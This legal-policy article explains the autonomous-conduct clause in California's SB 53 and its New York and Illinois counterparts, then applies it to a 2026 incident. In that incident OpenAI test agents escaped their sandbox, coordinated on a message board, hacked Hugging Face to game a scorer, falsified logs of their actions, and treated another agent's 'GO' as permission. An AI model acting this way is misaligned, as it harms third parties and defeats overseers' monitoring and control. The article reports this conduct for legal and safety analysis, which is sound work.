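# Counting harm done by AI systems acting on their own under AI safety laws

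## What the autonomous-conduct clause says

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a 2025 law, addresses the risk that the most powerful AI models will cause mass death or enormous property loss. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that it was the first American law of its kind. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

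An AI safety law like SB 53 has to define in advance which events count as catastrophes. Some are easy to describe, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help. Harm that an AI system does by itself, without any human intending it, is harder to describe. The worry is mainly about AI agents, which are AI models set up to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. Under SB 53, whether such harm counts depends partly on whether the same act would have been a crime if a human had done it. This test is the crime comparison, and the part of the definition that contains it is the autonomous-conduct clause.

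### Harm without a criminal

The comparison is there because a crime normally has both a conduct element (actus reus), which is the outward act and its result, and a mental state (mens rea), which is what the offender intended, knew or disregarded. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another diner's umbrella, believing it to be their own, does the same outward act as a thief but does not commit theft, because they did not intend to steal. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 20* (2021) gives California's general rule, dating from 1872, that every crime needs a "union, or joint operation of act and intent, or criminal negligence".

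Courts look for that union in a person, or in a company, which the law treats as a person for many purposes. An AI system is neither, and it has no legal status, so it cannot be liable for anything, as the legal news site Legal Cheek explains in its account of *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The paper warns of "liability gaps" in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does.

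Often a human will be to blame. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, argues that if a robot malfunctions because of inadequate programming or testing, holding the responsible human liable can be an adequate solution. But this requires finding an individual who was reckless or negligent in producing, coding or training the machine. There may be no such individual when hundreds of people helped to build a model and none of them chose its behaviour line by line. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that criminal law falls short in these cases, where an AI causes certain kinds of harm and nobody can identify a person behind it who committed a crime.

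If SB 53 covered only crimes that people commit with AI, it would not count an agent emptying a bank on its own initiative, because nobody would have had the mental state for theft. Yet the legislature's findings, at the head of the act, list "loss of control" among the dangers of advanced AI, and include malfunctions as well as malicious uses. Comparing the AI's conduct to a crime lets the law use the familiar categories of murder and theft without first having to identify a person who committed the crime.

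### The text and its parts

SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models. It defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The two authors expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon.

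The central term is "catastrophic risk", in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that something a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm has to amount to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or to property damage and losses above $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

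- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

The middle item is the autonomous-conduct clause. Taken with the words that govern all three items, it has four parts.

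| Part | Words of the statute | Question for whoever applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight condition | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Was a human watching or steering in a way that mattered? |
| Kind of conduct | "cyberattack", or what "would constitute the crime of" murder, assault, extortion or theft | Was it a cyberattack? If not, would a human who did this have committed one of the four crimes? |
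| Causal link | "materially contribute"; "a single incident involving a frontier model" | Did the model contribute enough to this harm? |
| Size of harm | "more than 50 people" or "more than one billion dollars" | Was the harm large enough? |

An event has to meet all four conditions. If an agent steals $10 million with nobody watching, the theft meets the oversight condition and passes the crime comparison, but it still falls far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one.

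As the clause is worded, the comparison to human crimes applies only to the four named crimes. A cyberattack counts whether or not it would be a crime if a human did it. The act does not define "cyberattack" or "meaningful", and it does not use the term "AI agent". The list of four crimes is closed, and arson, kidnapping and manslaughter are not on it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, meaning theft by lying to the owner. Singer and Phillips-Robins paraphrase the clause as covering "serious crimes", which is a fair summary for a general reader but broader than the text.

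Some harms from a runaway system also count without the comparison. If a model evades its developer's control and more than 50 people die as a result, the item on evading control covers the deaths, regardless of how a criminal court would have classified them. The autonomous-conduct clause therefore matters most when a model has not evaded anyone's control but does something terrible with the freedom its user gave it.

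Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section lists several exclusions from the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software is also excluded, unless the model materially contributed to it. A separate section excludes any fall in the value of shares.

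### One killing, two ways

A hypothetical case shows how the oversight condition and the crime comparison work together. A freight company uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to run the signals on a railway line that the company shares with a rival's passenger trains. The agent sends a passenger train into a stationary one, and sixty people die.

In one version, a manager wanted the crash, told the agent to cause it and approved each change of signal. This is murder, even though the manager used an agent. Under the rule in Justia's *California Penal Code Section 31* (2016), everyone concerned in a crime is a principal in it, whether or not they directly commit the act. The autonomous-conduct clause does not apply, because a human supervised the agent throughout. The agent also used none of the listed kinds of weapon and evaded nobody's control, so these sixty deaths seem to fall outside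 SB 53's definition. That is less odd than it looks for a law about catastrophes, because the manager can already be prosecuted for murder.

In the other version, the manager asked only for more track time and went home. The agent worked out that a crash would put the rival out of business, and arranged one. The manager may have been careless but did not intend anyone's death, and a prosecutor would struggle to call the manager's conduct murder. The clause applies here and the deaths count, because nobody was supervising the agent and a human signaller who did the same thing for the same reason would be guilty of murder.

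One event could be both an ordinary crime and an incident under the clause. A manager who orders the crash and then leaves the agent to plan and carry it out is guilty of murder, and the agent has arguably acted without meaningful oversight. The second version also assumes that an agent can have a reason for what it does in the sense that murder requires.

### Counting without convicting

The clause does not convict or sentence anyone in either version of the railway case. The forum user tlevin, in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), shortens it to "autonomous crime", which is convenient but suggests that a crime has taken place. The statute's more careful wording describes what the conduct would have been if a human had done it, and in the second version no human did. Abbott and Sarch explore whether the law should hold an AI itself criminally liable, but SB 53 does not do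 that. The clause is closer to a coroner's finding of homicide, which classifies a death but leaves guilt for another court to decide.

The clause also does not make the developer guilty of what its model did. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements, or departing from its own published framework. If the developer of the railway agent had committed none of these violations, it would owe nothing under SB 53 for the sixty deaths. The families could still sue and a prosecutor could still bring charges, because the act leaves every duty under other laws in place.

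The clause helps set the scope of developers' duties. Most of these fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Cal OES runs an online portal for these summaries and for reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

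The definition also applies to whistleblower protections. A developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for handling these risks who reports, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Labor Code uses the same definition, but with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". Such an employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a danger from an agent that runs on a smaller model, even though the company's own reporting duties do not cover that agent.

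The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Each violation carries a civil penalty of at most $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to impose it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The committee also noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but the law sets no limit on those risks. Enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group.

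### Applying the clause to events that have not happened

Nearly all of these duties concern risk. When a developer writes its framework or assesses a new model, it must judge whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will someday, without supervision, do something on a catastrophic scale that would be theft or murder if a human did it. The developer has to make this judgment without an incident to investigate or a record of what an agent did.

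OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for SB 53, shows how one developer applies the clause. OpenAI puts autonomous conduct that would be one of the four crimes under the heading "loss of control", together with evading the controls of a developer or user. Cyberattacks have a separate heading, which mostly covers models that help human attackers, though its top tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk according to how autonomous they are, how well they can deceive and whether they might take unauthorised action. Models in the lowest tier complete complex tasks but fall short of human experts, while those in the highest outperform the best experts, work alone for long periods and may be impossible to monitor reliably. OpenAI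 describes most of this scheme as exploratory.

None of the three tiers mentions murder, assault, extortion or theft. The crimes help define the category, but OpenAI measures ability. Shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic announced a similar framework, with tiers of capability for cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Measuring capability is probably sensible, since a model that is not yet in use has no conduct to compare with a human's. But it makes the exact wording of the clause, such as which crimes it lists and what mental state they require, hardly matter at the assessment stage.

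The clause matters after something has gone wrong, because one of the four types of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. To decide whether an event is of this type, a developer may have to apply the clause to what an agent did. Singer and Phillips-Robins call the threshold for reporting high. In the best-known test of it so far, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold.

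## How the wording changed from SB 1047 to the laws in force

The autonomous-conduct clause goes back to SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have since rewritten or copied the clause, and the versions differ more than they first appear to. An early draft covered any crime, whereas SB 53 lists four. For part of 2024, the clause's comparison to a crime also assumed a guilty mind, which no later version does.

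### SB 1047 in 2024

The broadest version dates from March 2024. It covered cases in which a model acting autonomously did $500 million or more of damage through conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for an April hearing. This item applied to any crime and measured harm only in dollars, with no separate threshold for deaths.

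By early June the drafters had added requirements that the conduct violate the Penal Code, California's main criminal statute, and cause bodily harm or the theft of, or harm to, property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) prints both that wording and the committee's replacement. The new clause covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model autonomously doing what would be "a serious or violent felony".

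The Penal Code lists which felonies count as serious and which count as violent. Arson and kidnapping are on both lists but ordinary theft is on neither, so a model's theft of $500 million from bank accounts would probably have fallen outside the clause. The theft might still have counted under the bill's catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity", which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has. The committee explained many of its June amendments in detail, but for the change to felonies it gave only the general aim of clarifying the bill's scope and requirements.

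Both June versions called for a comparison with a human who had the mental state that the crime requires ("the necessary mental state" in the earlier draft, "the requisite mental state" in the committee's). Read literally, this means that the mental state is assumed and only the conduct is compared. Suppose an AI agent that runs a port warehouse misreads a temperature sensor, overheats a stack of batteries and burns down half the port. The fire would count under this reading because a human who did the same thing with an arsonist's intent would have committed arson, even though a human who made the same mistake would not have.

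The bill that reached the governor replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight". It also replaced the reference to felonies with a reference to any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to soliciting or abetting such a crime. This open reference brought theft back in. The bill dropped the assumption about mental state. The words on intent, recklessness and gross negligence define which crimes count, and exclude offences that require no guilty mind or only ordinary carelessness. They leave open whether the AI system must itself have had something like intent. If it must, the port fire looks like an accident and does not count. If whoever applies the clause may still assume the intent, the fire counts.

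Nathan Calvin described the last big round of changes in a public note, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin gives no reason for the new wording on oversight or mental state, but he writes that the amendment limited the bill to harms "caused or materially enabled" by a developer to make clear that SB 1047 was not meant to override ordinary tort law. If someone turns a safe model into a dangerous one, and could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, he explains, tort law would not treat the original developer as having caused the harm.

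One other change that affected autonomous conduct has a recorded reason. Until June, the bill counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a model the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that "an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree" might not be covered, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had only wanted to exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere, so the committee narrowed the exemption to publicly accessible information. SB 53 has a similar exclusion.

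### New York's first version

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) reports that SB 1047 inspired New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and the wording of the clause shows the influence. The text that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covers conduct that would be a crime under the state's penal law "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or the soliciting or abetting of such a crime. It also uses SB 1047's causal phrase, "caused or materially enabled". Its threshold differs from SB 1047's and requires death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages.

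Under the oversight condition in the New York State Senate's June 3 print, the model had to act with "limited human intervention". The next print changed this to "no meaningful human intervention", which is harder to satisfy. An agent whose operator checks it once a day and sometimes corrects it meets the earlier condition, but arguably not the later one. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a log of the bill's progress, dates the new print to June 9, three days before the Senate passed the bill. Morgan Lewis was still giving the older wording in July, so other summaries of the act from that summer may do the same.

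The June 9 print also narrowed the text around the clause. Under the earlier version, a developer could be held responsible for harm that another human inflicted if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the later version, the developer could be held responsible only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or mitigated the harm. The drafters also removed the creation of a model from the list of activities that could lead to critical harm, leaving its use, storage and release. The printed bill does not explain these changes.

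The clause mattered more in this act than in any other version, because a critical harm could arise only through a weapon of mass destruction or through autonomous conduct. The act did not list cyberattacks or evading control separately. Harm from an unsupervised model that shut down a power grid would have counted only if a human who did the same would have committed a crime under New York's penal law.

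### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was before the California legislature during the same months, again backed by two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises the July 8 text, which covered conduct "with limited human intervention" that would be extortion, theft or "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it. The felony wording came from the Assembly committee in June 2024. Adding theft and extortion meant that the bill also covered the quiet bank robbery, which the felony wording alone would have missed.

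The version that Newsom signed that September differs in several ways:

- The condition on oversight became stricter, as it had in New York. "Limited human intervention" turned into "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- Murder and assault replaced the serious and violent felonies, so arson and kidnapping no longer counted.
- Cyberattacks moved into the autonomous-conduct clause. In July a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" had been a separate item with no condition on oversight. Under the final text, an attack that a human hacker steers from start to finish does not count as a cyberattack.
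- The number of dead or seriously injured fell from more than 100 to more than 50, which widened the definition.
- The harm now had to come from "a single incident", where the July text had also allowed for a scheme or a course of conduct.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its own July amendments, and none of them changed the clause. When the committee took the bill up again on September 11, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the Assembly had substantially amended it on the floor since July, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) attributes "significant changes" in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers but doesn't connect them to this clause. Neither the committee's July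 summary nor City & State explains why the felonies were replaced with murder and assault. The new wording was easier for other states to borrow, because every state has a crime of murder, while "serious felony" refers to a list in California's own code.

### New York and Illinois adopt California's words

New York borrowed SB 53's wording within months. Governor Kathy Hochul often agrees to sign a bill only if lawmakers promise to amend it at once, according to the New York Law Journal's account of the RAISE Act (2025). For this act, she first proposed replacing the entire text with one taken nearly verbatim from SB 53. She signed the original bill in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. This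 objection is the closest thing to a stated reason for dropping New York's own clause, but it concerns the bill as a whole.

According to City & State, the sponsors won back several things, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, in place of California's 15 days, and a new state office to oversee developers. They did not win back the reference to New York's penal law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeals and replaces the first text. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same three items and three exclusions as SB 53, in the same words, apart from numbering and punctuation. The four types of critical safety incident also match. Hochul signed the bill on March 27, 2026.

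When New York adopted California's wording, it narrowed the crimes covered by its autonomous-conduct clause from all those in its penal law to the four that California names. But the new wording added an item for models that evade control, and it counts cyberattacks without comparing them to a human crime.

Illinois followed in the summer. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill, then titled "BUSINESS-TECH", had been idle since April 2025 when a senator filed the first floor amendment on May 11, 2026. It passed both houses on May 29, after a House vote of 110 to 0. Legislators had little time to write a new definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53's clause word for word, along with the rest of the definition, its exclusions and the types of incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)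 calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6 and said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

Illinois's additions are outside the definition. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the act has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's. Both acts take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's version is in force for now.

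SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act each tied the comparison to a particular state's criminal code. The three current laws refer only to "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" and do not specify whose definition applies. States define assault and theft differently, so regulators in New York and California could reach different conclusions about the same conduct even though the laws use the same words.

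The table sets the main versions side by side.

| Version | Oversight wording | Crimes covered | Mental state | Causal verb | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "autonomously" | Any | Not mentioned | "enable" | $500 million |
| SB 1047, committee text of June 2024 | "autonomously" | Serious or violent felonies | Assumed: a human "with the requisite mental state" | "caused or enabled" | Mass casualties or $500 million |
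| SB 1047, final | "limited human oversight" | Any Penal Code crime with the stated mental state, or soliciting or abetting one | Intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | "no meaningful human intervention" | Any penal law crime with the stated mental state, or soliciting or abetting one | Intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "caused or materially enabled" | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion |
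| SB 53, July 2025 draft | "limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Not mentioned | "materially contribute" | More than 100 people or $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended; Illinois SB 315 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Murder, assault, extortion, theft; cyberattacks without a comparison | Not mentioned; depends on the crime | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people or $1 billion |

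The last row omits soliciting and abetting, but this probably matters less than it seems. If an agent talked a stranger into poisoning a reservoir and people died, a human who did what the agent did could be guilty of murder, which is on the list. California law treats everyone concerned in a crime as a principal in it.

### What the definition was for

The consequences of meeting the definition shrank even more than the list of crimes. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The first RAISE Act had a similar ban, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The crime comparison in those bills therefore affected whether a company could release its product, and a vague clause could have cost the company a lot of money.

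Wiener stressed the difference when he announced amendments to SB 53, ending one message with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 has no ban on release, and New York dropped its ban in negotiations with Hochul. The amended RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The comparison now mainly helps determine which risks a developer must write about and which disasters it must report. A regulator can probably tolerate some vagueness in such a clause, which may be why nobody settled the question about mental state that SB 1047's final text left open.

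The reporting duties narrowed too. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even without a crime or catastrophe. The July draft of SB 53 dropped this category but covered any loss of control that damaged property and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. The final text covers these two kinds of incident only if they involve death or bodily injury. If no one is killed or injured, a developer has to report only a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

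New York and Illinois copied these limits along with the definition. Under the RAISE Act as first passed, a developer could have had to file a report within 72 hours if its agent broke into another company's systems without being asked and the break-in was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer would not have needed to determine whether a human intruder would have been guilty of theft, or whether the losses reached $1 billion.

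## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, but hundreds of agents took part, and Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test they were taking.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff ran the test with fewer safeguards than the public products have, to measure what the models could do. They put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and meant to keep it off the internet and away from agents working on other tasks.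 Staff had not asked the agents to attack an outside company.

Some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems to get out of their test environment and onto the internet.

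*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest count of the agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had improvised, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They did not need to trick it, because they had already worked out how to produce the flags and OpenAI's version of the scorer would have accepted them.

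According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers between July 11 and July 13 and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, login credentials and some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an early report by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

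Two models took part in the intrusion. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which was already on sale to the public in a more restricted form. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of METR's investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. KQED repeated a Bloomberg count of three models. OpenAI's later report names only two in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it also describes a third that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

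Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the limits of the task. One wrote that "the system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Who noticed, and when

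OpenAI's two accounts give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, during earlier work. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they need not stop the run. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that someone or something has taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
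| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an attacker has breached its systems. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
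| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its involvement public. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, KQED reports. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then it had asked Hugging Face about the attack. It made the connection after it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

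Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this. It says some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but that the leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. When staff later ran the current version on records of the incident, they found it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

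Outsiders have been able to check the agents' behaviour much better than OpenAI's own. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so they used those models to read most of the material. METR warns that AI tools were often unreliable at this.

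OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, limiting it to June 26 through July 13. Nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR's figures for agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the table's account of what staff knew in May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that there is still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

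### The intrusion as a catastrophic risk

The intrusion fits much of the autonomous-conduct clause. No person directed or approved the attack, and breaking into a company's servers is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense of the word. The clause covers cyberattacks without asking whether the same conduct by a human would be a crime, though that would have been easy to show here. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose. Chaudhry said that would be "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and probably a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

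The item on models that evade their developer's control also seems to fit, since OpenAI tried and failed to keep the agents off the internet. But both items have the same threshold of harm, and the intrusion was far below it.

A catastrophe is only one of the four types of critical safety incident that a developer must report.

| Type of critical safety incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face intrusion |
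|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or someone altering or copying them without permission | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
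| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Arnold and Llerena (2026) provide the detailed legal analysis in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure. They rule out the first three types because each requires actual harm of a kind that did not occur. They then divide the deception category into three elements, all of which an event must meet.

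The first is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is possible, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may have just used every means they had to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

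The deception must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was not designed to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

Finally, the deception must take place "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They expect this to be the hardest element to satisfy. The ability to hack on its own makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities. An intrusion with limited financial cost and no injuries is also far less serious than mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

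The reports published on August 26 strengthen the case on the first element. METR found that agents researched how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions. They learned to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such false entries. The false entries that investigators saw, however, were small tests of the method and easy to spot. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

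It is hard to say what counts as "controls or monitoring". A scorer grades an agent's work and does not restrain it, so cheating a scorer may not qualify. But OpenAI could also use the transcripts that the agents falsified to find out what the agents had done. A cautious developer could reasonably treat the falsification as meeting the first element.

The last element is still the main obstacle, because the statute as worded requires the manner of the deception to show the increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that models now have abilities that make loss of control possible, which sounds like such a risk. But the deception that METR found was minor, and the most alarming things about the intrusion were its speed and the number of agents that worked together. On the facts now public, Arnold and Llerena's doubts about the reporting duty seem justified,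 though the question is closer than it looked in July.

### The state's reading and the press's

The state announced its view before most of this evidence was available. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the emergency office that receives incident reports, told an Assembly committee on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and OpenAI published their reports 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every breach or hack. In Mission Local's account, neither Snow nor the spokesperson explained which element was missing.

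Some press coverage gave a different reason, that the law excludes safety evaluations altogether, but the law's text does not support this. Its only exception for evaluations is in the deception category, and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described it as covering certain incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", including injuries and deaths.

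Such an exception makes sense because researchers often set up tests in which a model has a chance to deceive them, and without it a successful test might be a reportable incident. But the exception does not protect a developer whose test harms other people. If the agents had attacked a hospital during the same evaluation and a patient had died, OpenAI could not have used the exception to avoid reporting a loss of control that caused a death.

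KQED's account also leaves out deception, the only category under which the Hugging Face intrusion could plausibly have been reportable. It describes reportable incidents as those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but deception of the developer is reportable even if it causes no harm, as long as it shows enough risk.

Even with a report, the state might not have learned much. Arnold and Llerena note that the current laws require little more than the incident's date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures contained far more, but the company chose what to disclose and when. They also object that a developer must establish whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public before reporting it, when the purpose of a report is to help the government find that out.

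### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

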